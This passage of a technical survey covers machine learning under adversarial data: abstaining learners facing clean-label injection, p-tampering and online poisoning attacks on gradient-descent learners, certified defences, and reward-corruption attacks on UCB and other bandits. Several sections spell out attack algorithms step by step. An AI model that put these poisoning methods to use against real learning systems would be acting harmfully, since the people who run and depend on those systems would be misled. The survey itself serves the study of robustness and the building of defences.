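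Edelman and Goel proved that some loss is unavoidable, even for a class of VC dimension 1. Their example amounts to a system of nested folders, each with 1,000 subfolders. Each classifier labels the folders on one path from the top to a hidden file as positive. The VC dimension is 1 because an inner folder cannot be positive when the outer one is negative, and two folders on separate branches cannot both be positive. A million rounds are split into 1,000 blocks. In each block, the learner sees random subfolders of the folder that the path has reached, and exactly one of that folder's 1,000 subfolders is positive. One block, chosen at random, is clean, and the attacker injects the rest.

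A learner that always predicts "negative" errs when the positive subfolder first appears, which happens in about 63% of the blocks, so it makes about 630 mistakes. One that always abstains is penalised for all 1,000 rounds of the clean block. On each unfamiliar subfolder, guessing and abstaining both add at least 1/1,000 to the expected total of mistakes and penalised abstentions, so no mixture of the two gets that total below about 400. In general the total is of order √T. A learner that knew the clean distribution could recognise the clean block, abstain on the other 999 without penalty and make at most one mistake.

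Goel and colleagues had already proved bounds within a logarithmic factor of √T for classes of VC dimension 1 and for boxes with sides parallel to the axes. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension d, against an oblivious attacker. It bounds mistakes at order T^(3/4) and clean abstentions at order d²(log T)^(5/3) × T^(3/4). At a million rounds the abstention bound is larger than T even for d = 1, so the guarantee is useful only for much longer runs.

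Blanchard and colleagues then found the exact trade-off, up to constant factors. For any α from 0 up to 1, a learner can keep its mistakes to order T^α and its clean abstentions to order dT^(1−α). For each VC dimension d, there is a class on which no learner can do better on both. Ignoring constants, the formulas give the following values for d = 10 and a million rounds.

| α | Mistakes | Clean abstentions |
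|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 32 | 316,000 |
| ½ | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| ¾ | 32,000 | 316 |

The two errors balance at √(dT), or about 3,200 each.

The new algorithm replaces the probabilities with a weighted total over sets of past inputs. A set counts if its labels could change in any way while some classifier still fits all the other labels, and a set of size k has weight β^k. Because this is a total and not a share, padding the history with copies does not dilute it. A mistake still shrinks the total to ¾ of its previous value or less. However, each new example can now raise it by a factor of up to 1 + β, so mistakes can continue at a rate proportional to β.

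Blanchard and colleagues limit the clean abstentions by assuming an oblivious attacker, who fixes all injections in advance, so that every order of the clean inputs is equally likely. In any history, only about 2d/β inputs would make the learner abstain if they came last, and the newest clean input is no more likely than any other clean input to be one of them. Summing over all rounds gives on the order of (d/β) log T clean abstentions, and giving older inputs more weight removes the logarithm. The argument needs only a random order of arrival, but a filter whose legitimate mail changes over the years does not meet this condition.

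With constants included, the version without age weights guarantees at most about 11,000 mistakes and 39,000 clean abstentions at d = 10, T = 1,000,000 and β = √(d/T). The general lower bound on the total is √(dT)/1,024, or about three errors. The bounds therefore match in how they grow with d and T, but they leave a wide range for the actual number of errors.

### Hidden labels and attackers who react

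Under censored feedback, the learner receives a label only when it predicts. For example, a mail filter gets no label for a doubtful message that it sets aside unread. If the learner is given the clean distribution, this restriction makes no difference, because the algorithm uses only the labels of its mistakes, which it still receives.

If the learner doesn't see the label when it abstains, it cannot just store the labels it does see, because its own decisions determine which clean examples it remembers, and these no longer arrive in random order. Blanchard and colleagues' learner instead stores every input without its label, uses labels only after mistakes, and periodically starts again with the full class. This adds of order d log³ T abstentions on clean examples, which is small next to √(dT) in long runs.

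Adaptive attackers are harder to handle when the clean distribution is unknown. If the attacker chooses injections after seeing the clean inputs, reordering those inputs would change the injections, so the reordering argument fails. Blanchard and colleagues get the same dependence on T, up to logarithms, only for classes of finite "reduction dimension". Yu and Blanchard introduced this condition, which limits how many different subclasses can result from fixing a few labels. Linear classifiers satisfy it, but with p input features the bounds contain a factor of p⁵(log T)⁵. Even with two features, this factor is about 16 million at a million rounds, so the bounds guarantee nothing in that case. It is still unknown whether every class of finite VC dimension is learnable against an adaptive attacker.

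Edelman and Goel had earlier obtained a total error of order T^(2/3), up to logarithms, for linear classifiers in the plane. They did so even though an attacker who adds correctly labelled examples to a fixed training set can defeat these classifiers. That attacker can use any number of examples to spoil one prediction. In the injection model, a spoiled prediction adds only one error to the learner's total, provided that the learner classifies the injected examples correctly or abstains on them.

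### When labels can be wrong

All of these algorithms discard a classifier as soon as it contradicts a label. Suppose the true cut-off is 0.5 and a message with score 0.9 arrives wrongly labelled as legitimate. The cautious learner now treats every score below 0.9 as legitimate. It misclassifies the next spam message in that range, and after that no cut-off fits its data.

Heinzler (2025), in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, studied cut-offs when the clean distribution is known and random noise flips each label with probability η < ½. The learner collects 16 ln T/(1 − 2η)² labels from the middle third of the gap, then discards the cut-offs that make many more errors on those labels than the best one does.

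Using only inputs in the middle third prevents the attacker from skewing the comparison by choosing where to place injected inputs. Wherever the inputs lie in the middle third, all the cut-offs in at least one of the outer thirds disagree with the true cut-off on at least half of those inputs. Each update therefore removes about a third of the gap with high probability.

In expectation, the learner makes at most one more mistake than the true cut-off would, but its abstentions grow like log² T. With 20% of labels flipped and a million rounds, the bound is about 45,000 clean abstentions, compared with 29 when all labels are correct.

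Heinzler's attacker cannot choose which labels are wrong and can inject only inputs that the clean distribution could produce. The method also doesn't extend easily to learners that take risks to learn from mistakes. An attacker could keep sending inputs from outside the middle third, so the learner goes on making mistakes without ever collecting enough labels to update.

*Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) removed most of these restrictions. Labels may be arbitrary, the clean distribution is unknown, and the attacker may be adaptive. The bound now limits how many more mistakes the learner makes than the best classifier in the class.

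The method uses brackets, which for cut-offs are pairs of cut-offs. Each bracket has a rule that abstains on any score between the two. If the best cut-off lies inside the bracket, the rule makes only mistakes that the best cut-off would also make. The learner divides time into blocks and starts each block by building a set of brackets that contain no past inputs, one of which surrounds the best cut-off. Within the block, it picks a rule at random for each input, favouring rules with fewer mistakes. Since no past clean input fell inside these brackets, few future ones will. The learner does not need to work out which past inputs were clean, because the brackets contain no past inputs at all.

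Apart from factors that depend on the class, this gives √(T^(1+α)) excess mistakes and T^(1−α) clean abstentions. Both are T^(2/3) at α = ⅓, or 10,000 for a million rounds. With the class factors included, but still without its constant, the formula allows about 130,000 excess mistakes for linear classifiers with ten features. The method also covers neural networks built from threshold units, but not every class of finite VC dimension, because some classes of dimension 2 need far too many brackets.

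When all labels are correct, the same method gives better bounds for linear classifiers against adaptive attackers. With two features, a million rounds and α = ½, the bounds are about 30,000 mistakes and 1,500 abstentions on clean examples, ignoring constant factors.

With arbitrary labels, however, the attacker can influence the benchmark, as with regret, because mistakes on injected inputs count towards it. Suppose again that the true cut-off is 0.5, and the attacker sends messages with scores between 0.5 and 0.9, all labelled legitimate. Once these messages outnumber the real spam in that range, the best cut-off overall is about 0.9. A learner that lets all of that spam through then has no excess mistakes.

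### When abstaining has a cost

None of these guarantees limits the total number of abstentions. If the filter passes doubtful messages to a human reviewer, an attacker who injects 900,000 messages may fill the reviewer's queue with all of them, and the learner's error, as the model defines it, is still zero. A processor that waits on injected inputs is no slower than one that never guesses, but a clinic or a moderation team has limited staff to handle abstentions. The learner also cannot measure its performance, because it receives no feedback on which abstentions were on clean inputs.

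Penalizing every abstention would remove the loophole but also most of the positive results. An attacker could then return to binary search, and on each message the learner would have to either risk a mistake or abstain and take the penalty.

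## A model updated from a tampered data stream

If a model learns continuously and cannot abstain when it is unsure, whatever an attacker puts into the stream affects its later predictions. The attacker is also at a disadvantage, because they must decide what to do with each example before they see the next one.

### Tampering at random moments

In p-tampering, as under malicious noise, the attacker gains control of each arriving example with probability p. The attacker knows the learning algorithm and all the examples so far, and can draw more from the honest source. They may replace an example only with one that this source could have produced, so every label is correct. Cryptographers studied such attacks first, according to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020). Saeed Mahloujifar and Mohammad Mahmoody applied them to learning in 2017.

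Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2017), in *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks*, constructed an attack that works against any learner whose result depends on its data. Let f be 1 if training ends badly, for instance with a model that misclassifies a chosen message, and 0 otherwise. Let g be the current probability of a bad end if the rest of the stream is honest. A candidate example d would change this probability to v(d), and the average of v(d) over honest examples is g. When the attacker gets to tamper, they

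1. take the example that has arrived,
2. discard it with probability (1 − v)/(2 − p − (1 − p)g), draw a fresh honest example and repeat this step,
3. pass on the first example that they do not discard.

Harmful examples have a high v and are more likely to survive. Counting the times when the attacker cannot tamper, the learner receives d with its honest probability multiplied by

(1 − p + p·v(d)) / (1 − p + p·g).

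The proof uses D for the denominator in step 2. An example d survives with probability ((1 − p)(1 − g) + v)/D, and the average of this probability over honest examples is (1 − p + pg)/D. Since the attacker repeats until one survives, tampering multiplies the probability of d by the ratio of the first expression to the second. Weighting that ratio by p and adding 1 − p for the untouched case gives the formula.

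For example, suppose g is 40% and the next example is equally likely to raise it to 60% or lower it to 20%. With p = 10%, the harmful example arrives with probability 0.5 × 0.96/0.94 = 51.1%, and the average chance of failure rises to 40.4%. An attacker who always chose the harmful example would get 42% from this step. The milder rule makes the proof work over many steps, because the v of one example is the g of the next, so the numerator of each factor cancels the denominator of the following one. Over the whole stream, the attack multiplies the probability of each data sequence by (1 − p + p·f)/(1 − p + p·μ), where μ is the chance of failure without an attack. Averaging f over the tampered sequences gives

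chance of failure under attack = μ + pν/(1 − p + pμ),

where ν is the variance of f.

For a deterministic learner that either fails or does not, ν = μ(1 − μ), so by the formula the attack multiplies the odds of failure by 1/(1 − p). A PAC learner with δ = 1% then fails with probability 1.11% when p = 10%. Even an attacker who can only discard an example once and accept the next random draw multiplies the odds by 1 + p. For a randomised learner, f is the expected loss over the learner's own random choices. If f hardly varies with the data, the attack barely increases this loss.

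The attacker has to estimate v by simulating the rest of the training many times. For an accuracy of 0.01, the proof uses about 530,000 simulated runs per estimate. This counts as efficient in theory, but it would be far too slow against a large model.

### Choosing the moment

As with nasty noise, an attacker who can choose which examples to change does more damage, and here the difference is very large. Suppose invoices are spam and make up 1% of the mail, and a filter blocks them only if at least one was among its 300 training messages. The attacker can replace an invoice with a newsletter.

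| Attacker | Chance that the filter never sees an invoice |
|---|---|
| None | 4.9% |
| General p-tampering attack, p = 10% | 5.4% |
| Best p-tampering attack, p = 10% | 6.6% |
| Replaces up to 8 messages of their choice | over 99% |

The p-tampering attacker controls about 30 messages, but 90% of the invoices still reach the filter, so it learns about as much as it would from 270 honest messages. The attacker in the last row waits for invoices, and only three arrive on average.

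*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) proved that, for learners in general, about √n well-chosen changes among n training examples can turn a small chance of failure into near certainty. The proof relies on concentration of measure, the fact that nearly every random sequence lies within about √n changes of any set of sequences that is not extremely improbable. One example is the weakness of deterministic learners, where changing about 3,800 of a million coin tosses (3.8 times √n) reverses nearly every prediction.

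Knowing that suitable changes exist doesn't mean an attacker can find them. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, asked whether the search might be too slow to matter. They found a polynomial-time attack that needs only the past of the stream and uses only correct labels, provided that the learner already fails with some constant probability. Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, extended it to much smaller initial probabilities. To raise the chance of failure from ε to 1 − δ, their attacker needs a number of changes of order

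√(n × ln(1/(εδ))).

For a million examples and ε = δ = 1%, the formula gives about 3,000 changes, or 0.3% of the data, ignoring the constant factor. A learner can resist such an attacker only if its chance of failure is already tiny. With ε = e^(−n/100), the formula gives changes to a tenth of all examples.

These attacks make one bad event more likely, such as an error on a chosen input, but they don't necessarily ruin a model's average accuracy. Mahloujifar and colleagues proved that in the realizable setting, PAC learning is still possible under p-tampering for any p below 1. The examples that the attacker didn't touch are still a random sample, and the attacker's examples are correctly labeled, so they can't rule out the true classifier. A learner that outputs any classifier consistent with its data therefore needs only a little more than 1/(1 − p) times as many examples.

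The guarantee fails if the attacker sees each example before deciding whether to change it. Suppose there are 100 equally common kinds of message and the attacker may change 2% of a long stream. They can almost certainly replace every message of one kind with correctly labelled messages of other kinds. The learner then has no evidence about how to label the missing kind, so in the worst case its expected error is at least about 0.5%, however long the stream.

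### Attacking a model trained by gradient descent

Online gradient descent is a common way to update a model from a stream. After each example, the learner moves the model's weights a small distance in the direction that most reduces the loss on that example:

new weights = old weights − s × (gradient of the loss),

where s is the step size. If the model is a single number θ and the loss is half the squared distance to the latest observation z, the update becomes θ ← (1 − s)θ + sz. This is a running mean that gradually forgets old data.

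In a running mean, the order of the observations matters. With s = 0.01, the latest 100 observations carry 63% of the weight. An attacker allowed to change 100 of 10,000 observations can therefore control most of the weight in the final estimate by changing the last 100, compared with 1% in an ordinary average.

How much this helps the attacker depends on which models they want to harm. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) distinguishes a semi-online setting, where only the final model matters, from a fully-online one, where the attacker aims to do harm summed over every intermediate model. A stock-price predictor that is used while it learns is a fully-online case. In the running mean, an observation's weights across all later estimates add up to at most 1, so the attacker's 100 observations, however they are chosen, have at most 1% of the weight averaged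 over all 10,000 estimates.

Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker knows the whole stream in advance and may change at most K examples. The attacker calculates how a small change to each example would affect the objective through all the later updates. Since there are too many ways to choose K positions, the paper tries three shortcuts:

- changing whichever example currently has the largest effect,
- changing the best run of K consecutive examples,
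- changing a group at the start to teach the wrong model, then spreading the remaining changes evenly to reinforce it.

In experiments with linear classifiers on four datasets, attackers who took the order of the data into account did much more damage than those who ignored it. The final model was easier to damage than the whole series of models. Learners whose step size fell quickly were also more vulnerable, probably because early examples then largely determine the model and later honest examples hardly correct it.

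### The attack as a control problem

A real attacker rarely knows the future of the stream. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, treat the attacker as the decision-maker in an MDP whose environment is the learner. The parts of the MDP are

- the state, which is the current model together with the example that has just arrived,
- the action, which is the example that the attacker passes on instead,
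- the transition, in which the learner updates on that example and chance draws the next one,
- the cost, which is a weight λ times the model's distance from the attacker's goal, plus the size of the change to the example.

The attacker minimises the total cost, with later costs discounted by a factor γ per step. They know the learner's update rule but not the distribution of the data, so they estimate the distribution from the examples that have arrived. They then use model predictive control, which means that at each step they simulate a possible future, plan several changes, make only the first and plan again with the new information. In a second version, the attacker trains a neural network to choose the changes. This version also works when the attacker doesn't know the update rule.

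Both methods came close to the optimal attack in experiments on synthetic and real data, but the theory guarantees much less. If the attacker's estimate of the distribution is off by e in total, the extra cost is at most γCe/(1 − γ)², where C is the largest cost per step. For γ = 0.99 and a stream drawn from 1,000 possible examples, the resulting bound at 95% confidence exceeds the largest possible total cost until the attacker has seen about 14 million examples. The experiments are therefore better evidence that attackers can manage without knowing the distribution.

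### Greedy attackers and the jump in accuracy

A greedy attacker considers only how a change affects the next model. *Attacks on Online Learners* (2023) studied greedy attackers in a teacher–student setup, where a fixed "teacher" supplies the true labels and a "student" learns from them one at a time. The attacker changes only the labels. Greedy attacks were highly efficient, especially when the attacker tailored the change to each example.

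The running mean helps explain why an attacker may gain little from knowing future data. Changing one observation shifts later estimates by the same amount whatever other data arrive, so the best direction to push the estimate is always the same. When update steps are small, the random variation in honest data also largely averages out.

However, Zhang and colleagues found that a greedy method performed poorly compared with their planner, possibly because a greedy attacker undervalues lasting effects. In a running mean with s = 0.01, changing an observation by 1 moves the next estimate by only 0.01 but moves all later estimates by a total of 1. An attacker who weighs the penalty for a change against its effect on the next estimate alone counts only 1% of the benefit and changes too little. This problem disappears if the attacker has a fixed allowance per example or gives more weight to the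 immediate effect.

The teacher–student analysis also proved that accuracy changes abruptly once the attack exceeds a critical strength, and the experiments showed the same jump. As a simple example, suppose labels are numbers whose sign gives the class, and an attacker moves every label a fraction *a* of the way towards its opposite. A linear student then converges to the teacher's weights multiplied by 1 − 2*a*. At *a* = 0.4, the weights are a fifth of their proper size but every predicted sign is still right, whereas at *a* = 0.6 every sign is wrong. Monitoring accuracy alone would give no warning of this collapse, although the model's outputs would have been shrinking all along.

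The analysis assumes that the examples are independent and that the learner has no defences. It describes the state the model eventually settles into, so an attacker with little time might face a different trade-off.

### What filters can stop

Without a filter, one sufficiently extreme observation can move a running mean anywhere. Wang and Chaudhuri therefore assume that the learner forces every input feature into the range from −1 to 1, and their attacks succeed within that range.

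*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) considers defences for logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, trained by online gradient descent. Limiting the length of inputs limits how far an attacker can move this learner's weights. If no input is longer than R, no gradient is longer than R, so replacing one example changes one update by less than 2sR, where s is the step size. Because the loss is convex, later updates on untampered examples never widen the gap between the attacked model and the clean one if the steps are small. K replacements therefore move the final weights by less than 2KsR. With s = 0.01 and R = 1, ten replacements move them by less than 0.2.

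This protects the model against a few bad examples, but the bound grows with the length of the stream. If an attacker controls 1% of a million examples, the bound is 200, which may be far more than the attacker needs to reverse every prediction.

Filters also do little against clean-label attacks. Every example from a p-tampering attacker could have come from the honest source, so a filter that inspects examples one at a time cannot reject it without also rejecting honest data. When the attacker in the table replaces all the invoices, each of the 300 messages looks ordinary, and only the absence of invoices is unusual.

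### Certificates against attackers who adapt

The majority vote among models trained on separate parts of the data, described earlier for fixed samples, also works against adaptive attackers if the honest examples don't depend on the model. But in an endless stream with a constant rate of poisoning, every part eventually contains poisoned examples and the certificate becomes useless. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* bounds the effect of poisoning without modifying the learner, but does not cover attackers who react during training.

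*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) develops a certificate for this case. The attacker sees the model's entire history and poisons each example with a fixed probability p, sending anything within a bounded set. The certificate puts an upper limit on the attacker's long-run average gain, such as the model's average loss.

It uses a function λ of the model's weights, which anyone computing the certificate can choose freely. If the weights stay within a bounded region, λ cannot keep rising, so its increases and decreases cancel over a long run. The average loss is therefore the same as the average of

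loss now + expected λ after the next update − λ now,

and it cannot exceed the largest value of this expression over all possible weights and all poisoned examples that the attacker may send. Any λ gives a valid limit, but a poor choice gives a very loose one.

Consider again a running mean with s = 0.01. The honest observations have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2, and with probability 5% the attacker can substitute any value from −1 to 1. The loss is the squared error θ². With λ = 88.6θ², the worst poisoned value is 1 or −1, and for 1 the expression becomes

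−0.763θ² + 0.0877θ + 0.00078,

which is never more than 0.0033. (The case of −1 is its mirror image.) An attacker who always sends 1 achieves an average loss of 0.0029, so the certificate is close to the best possible. Without an attack, the loss is 0.0002.

For linear classifiers, Bose and colleagues also use a quadratic λ and make further approximations so that the calculation is feasible. The certificate limits the hinge loss, which is at least 1 for every misclassified example. A certificate of 0.3 would guarantee a long-run error rate of at most 30%, but one above 1 would guarantee nothing about errors.

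The paper tests the method on pairs of image classes from three datasets, with 1% to 5% of examples poisoned, and on a linear model that predicts how helpful people will find a chatbot's answers. For the image tasks, pretrained networks turned each image into 30 features, so only a small linear model learned from the stream. The loss on these tasks always stayed below the certified bound under three kinds of simulated attack, as it must if the bound is valid. The gap between the loss and the bound could mean either that the bound is loose or that a better attack exists.

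The certificates are also useful for choosing a learner's settings. Some combinations of step size and regularisation (a penalty on large weights) left the helpfulness model much more vulnerable than others. Computing a certificate requires the distribution of honest data, which an online learner doesn't have in advance, so Bose and colleagues chose the settings on related tasks. For a classifier that tells 1s from 7s, for instance, they used other pairs of digits. Settings that are safe on those pairs may not be safe on 1s and 7s.

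They report that adding random noise to the updates of a 20-dimensional running mean greatly reduced its error under attack. This is puzzling because, in the one-dimensional example, noise adds a positive term to the certificate and also increases the actual error, since it leaves the attacker's average pull unchanged.

The certificate covers a long-run average, so the harm can also be much greater for short periods. A model could be nearly useless for one day in a hundred and still meet a strict limit on its average loss.

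## A bandit whose rewards are altered

A bandit algorithm observes only the reward of the arm it pulls, so some attacks need very little total change to the rewards. Suppose arm A has an average reward of 0.6 and arm B has an average of 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The attacker wants the learner to pull B.

### The upper-confidence rule

A standard learner for this problem gives each arm a score and pulls the arm with the higher one. In the version that Jun, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, study, the score in round t is

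average reward so far + 3σ√(ln t / N),

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards and N is the number of times the learner has pulled the arm. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks with every pull and grows slowly while the learner ignores the arm, so even an arm that looks bad gets another try now and then. The rule is called UCB, for "upper confidence bound".

In the example, the bonus is 0.3√(ln t / N). Once the learner has pulled A many times, A's bonus is close to zero, and the learner goes back to B only when B's bonus exceeds the gap of 0.1, which happens while it has pulled B fewer than about 9 ln t times. In ten million rounds the learner pulls B about 144 times and loses a total reward of about 14.

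### Why the attack costs about log T

Now suppose the attacker subtracts 0.2 from the reward whenever the learner pulls A, and never touches B. A seems to pay 0.4, so the arms have swapped roles. The learner now pulls A only about 9 ln T times in T rounds, and the attacker pays 0.2 each time, or about 1.8 ln T in all. Ignoring noise, the rule gives these figures:

| Rounds | Pulls of A under attack | Attack cost | Loss under attack | Loss without attack |
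|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 | 8 | 96 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 97 | 19 | 9,990 | 10 |
| 10,000,000 | 144 | 29 | 999,986 | 14 |

The attack requires little total change to the rewards because the better it works, the less often the attacker has to act. Raising B's rewards by 0.2 would mislead the learner just as well, but the attacker would have to do it in almost every round, for a total change of about two million over ten million rounds.

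Jun and colleagues designed an attacker that, unlike this one, doesn't need to know how far A is ahead. Whenever the learner pulls A, the attacker makes the smallest cut to the reward that brings A's average below B's by a safety margin, which depends on how uncertain B's average still is. For ten million rounds of the example and one choice of margin, their theorem limits the total of these cuts to about 56 with 95% confidence. In their two-armed simulation of the same length, a UCB learner pulled the worse arm in all but two rounds under attack, compared with 156 times without the attack.

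In 2019, Fang Liu and Ness Shroff described an attack in which the attacker doesn't need to know which algorithm the learner uses. The attacker uses the true rewards to estimate how far A is ahead, adds a safety margin, and subtracts the total from A's reward.

Against UCB, one large cut requires even less total change to the rewards than many small ones. If the attacker lowers A's first reward by 1.3, A's average falls 1.2 below B's, and the learner does not return to A for about ten million rounds. Zuo (2020) proved in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* that a total change of order √(log T) is enough and that no attack on UCB can do much better. However, this cut turns a reward of 0.6 into −0.7, which a learner that checks rewards against their possible range would reject. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the attacker can report 0 for every pull of A. That takes about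 six pulls and a total change of about 3.5.

Another common algorithm, ε-greedy, usually pulls the arm with the best average reward but sometimes picks an arm at random. It therefore keeps pulling A occasionally, however bad A looks, and the attacker has to offset the true rewards from those pulls. Zuo proved that the attacker must then change the rewards by a total of at least order Δ log T, where Δ is the gap between the arms' mean rewards.

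### Learners that allow for corruption

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, asked whether a learner's regret could instead grow gradually with the total corruption C. They started from an elimination algorithm, which pulls the arms in turn and permanently drops an arm once its confidence interval lies entirely below another's. An attacker can make this algorithm drop the best arm by corrupting only the first few rounds.

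If the learner knows C, it can prevent this by widening the intervals. A total change of C moves an average over n pulls by at most C/n, so the learner adds C/n to the margin of error for each arm. Suppose the attacker applies the whole change to A. Ignoring noise, the apparent gap is then 0.1 − C/n, and the learner drops B once the gap exceeds the sum of the two added margins, 2C/n. That takes n = 30C pulls of each arm, and the pulls of B lose 3C in reward.

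With C = 29, the learner drops B after 870 pulls of each arm and has lost 87, whereas the UCB learner lost a million under the same budget. Lykouris and colleagues' original bound for this method added a loss of order C/Δ. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, sharpened this to order KC for K arms, however small the gap Δ.

No learner can avoid a loss of order C. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two arms has the higher mean reward, and the gap between them is 0.1. In each of the first 10C rounds, the attacker lowers the better arm's reward by 0.1, for a total of C. The arms look identical during these rounds, so any learner picks the worse one half the time on average and loses 10C × ½ × 0.1 = C/2. Lykouris and colleagues give this argument for a gap of 1.

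Some papers nevertheless report a smaller dependence on C. *Adversarially Robust Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithm with Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds* (2022), for example, bounds the extra regret by order √(CR), where R is the bound without corruption. Such results count the altered rewards as the learner's real rewards. By that measure, the learner in the coin-toss example loses nothing, because both arms are equally good.

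### Before or after the pull

Widening the intervals requires the learner to know C and increases its regret even if nobody attacks. Lykouris and colleagues avoided both problems by running about log T copies of the elimination algorithm and choosing one at random in each round, copy number ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ). Copy 10 handles about one round in 1,000, so if C is 1,000, it receives a total corruption of about 1 on average. It learns slowly but reliably, and when it drops an arm, all the faster copies drop it too.

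The drawback is a regret bound in which C is multiplied by logarithmic factors and by 1/Δ. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) reduced the extra loss to order KC with an algorithm called BARBAR, which does not need to know C either. BARBAR never permanently drops an arm. It works in increasingly long epochs and pulls arms at random, choosing those with higher estimated rewards more often. The proportions in each epoch depend only on the rewards from the previous epoch, so the effect of early corruption fades.

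These algorithms rely on the attacker choosing the corruption before the learner draws its arm. Suppose BARBAR pulls arm A in a random 100 of 10,000 rounds. An attacker who sees each pull first can lower A's average reward by 0.2 by reducing those 100 rewards by 0.2 each, for a total corruption of 20. An attacker who has to act before the pull doesn't know which rounds matter and must reduce A's reward by 0.2 in all 10,000, for a total of 2,000.

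The two ways of counting C described earlier reflect the same difference. The first adds up the largest planned change in each round, and the second adds up only the changes the learner sees, which is the attack cost. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) showed that choosing a way of counting is equivalent to choosing when the attacker acts. An attacker who reacts to the pull could instead plan a change for each arm beforehand, with only the change they carry out counted towards C.

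Robust learners can therefore exist even though a small attack can mislead UCB. Misleading a learner that picks its arms at random for ten million rounds may require changes totalling about two million by the first count, even if the learner sees only a few of them. UCB lacks this protection because it doesn't use randomness. Anyone who knows its past rewards can predict its next pull, so even an attacker who must act first can make only the changes that matter, which total just 29.

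Which attacker is realistic depends on the system. Lykouris and colleagues describe bots that repeatedly trigger an advertisement without clicking, to make it look unpopular. Before responding, such a bot can see which advertisement has appeared. Jun and colleagues point out that large recommendation systems often match rewards to actions in a separate step, where an intruder could see both. But someone who posts fake restaurant reviews usually acts before the system picks a restaurant to recommend.

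### The trade-off with clean regret

Against attackers who act after the pull, a learner's good performance on clean data limits how robust it can be. Wang and colleagues state a theorem, adapted from earlier results, that if an algorithm has regret R_T when C = 0, some attack with C of the same order as R_T makes its regret linear in T.

With two arms, the proof is short. Suppose the learner's expected regret on clean data is at most R, whichever arm is better.

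1. If A really paid 0.4 and B paid 0.5, every pull of A would lose 0.1. The learner would therefore pull A at most 10R times on average.
2. Now let A pay 0.6, and let the attacker subtract 0.2 whenever the learner pulls it. The learner sees exactly the same rewards as before, so it again pulls A at most 10R times.
3. The attacker pays at most 0.2 × 10R = 2R, and the learner loses 0.1 in every other round.

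For UCB over ten million rounds, R is about 14.4, so 2R is about 29, the figure in the table. Choosing arms at random doesn't help the learner, because the attacker sees which arm was pulled before altering the reward. The argument requires that the attacker can lower arm A's rewards without changing what the learner infers about arm B, which is not always possible when arms share features.

A learner can therefore withstand a larger attack only if its regret on clean data is higher. Wang and colleagues use the theorem to show that if a learner that isn't given C has a regret bound of the form T^α + C^β, with α at least ½ and below 1, then β must be at least 1/α. Otherwise an attack with C of order T^α would leave the regret sublinear, which contradicts the theorem. For α = ½, the best possible bound of this form is √T + C².

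The algorithm for this case works in phases that double in length. The learner allows for a large attack in early phases and for smaller and smaller attacks in later ones. If the real attack is larger than it allowed for, the learner may drop the best arm, but only when another arm with nearly the same average reward remains.

For two arms, the guarantees are as follows, up to constants and, in the last entry, logarithmic factors.

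| When the attacker acts | Learner told C | Learner not told C |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pull (planned changes count) | (log T)/Δ + C | (log² T)/Δ + C |
| After the pull (only changes seen count) | (log T)/Δ + C | √T + C² |

Over ten million rounds, √T is about 3,200, while UCB loses 14 on clean data. Even so, at C = 1,000 the last bound exceeds the most the learner can lose in this example, which is a million.

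With K arms, an attacker who acts after the pull can hide the best arm by altering its reward only when the learner tries it, so the learner has to try every arm many times to find the best one. Wang and colleagues prove that this forces a loss of order KC, whereas the extra loss can be of order C when the attacker must act before the pull.

### Checking some of the rewards

The learner can escape this trade-off if it can sometimes verify a reward, for example by auditing a sale. It can alternate between the two arms, verifying every reward, until one arm's average is clearly higher. It then pulls only that arm and ignores later rewards, so the attacker can't influence its choices however much they alter those rewards.

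With margins of 0.3√(ln T / n), this takes about 580 verified pulls of each arm over ten million rounds. The learner verifies about one round in 8,600 and loses about 58 in reward. This assumes that the attacker cannot falsify the checks and that the arms' average rewards do not change later.

Anshuka Rangi, Long Tran-Thanh, Haifeng Xu and Massimo Franceschetti proved in 2022 that order log T checks restore regret of order log T against any amount of corruption, and that no learner can do this with fewer. They also considered a learner limited to B checks, whose loss is of order C or T/√B, whichever is smaller, if the attacker must act before the pull. The T/√B term arises because B checks determine an average to within about 1/√B, so a learner that relies only on them loses at most about that much per round.

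### When arms share features

In a linear bandit, each arm has d known features, and its average reward is a weighted sum of those features with unknown weights. The two-armed bandit is the case where A has the features (1, 0) and B has (0, 1). Because the weights are the same for every arm, pulling one arm can provide information about others. This lets the learner handle very many arms, but one altered reward can distort its estimates for many of them.

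The distortion is worst for combinations of features that the learner has rarely tried. He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, therefore count rewards from unfamiliar arms for less when they estimate the unknown weights. In the two-armed case, with typical settings, the first reward from A might count for a tenth of an observation. Later rewards count for more, and each counts in full once A's rewards have together counted for about 100 observations.

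If the learner knows C, this method has regret of order d√T + dC, up to logarithmic factors, even when the attacker acts after the pull. Earlier bounds for the same setting had a term that multiplied C by √T. If the learner doesn't know C, it can run the method as if C were √T. Its regret is then of order d√T for any C up to √T, but may be linear in T for larger C.

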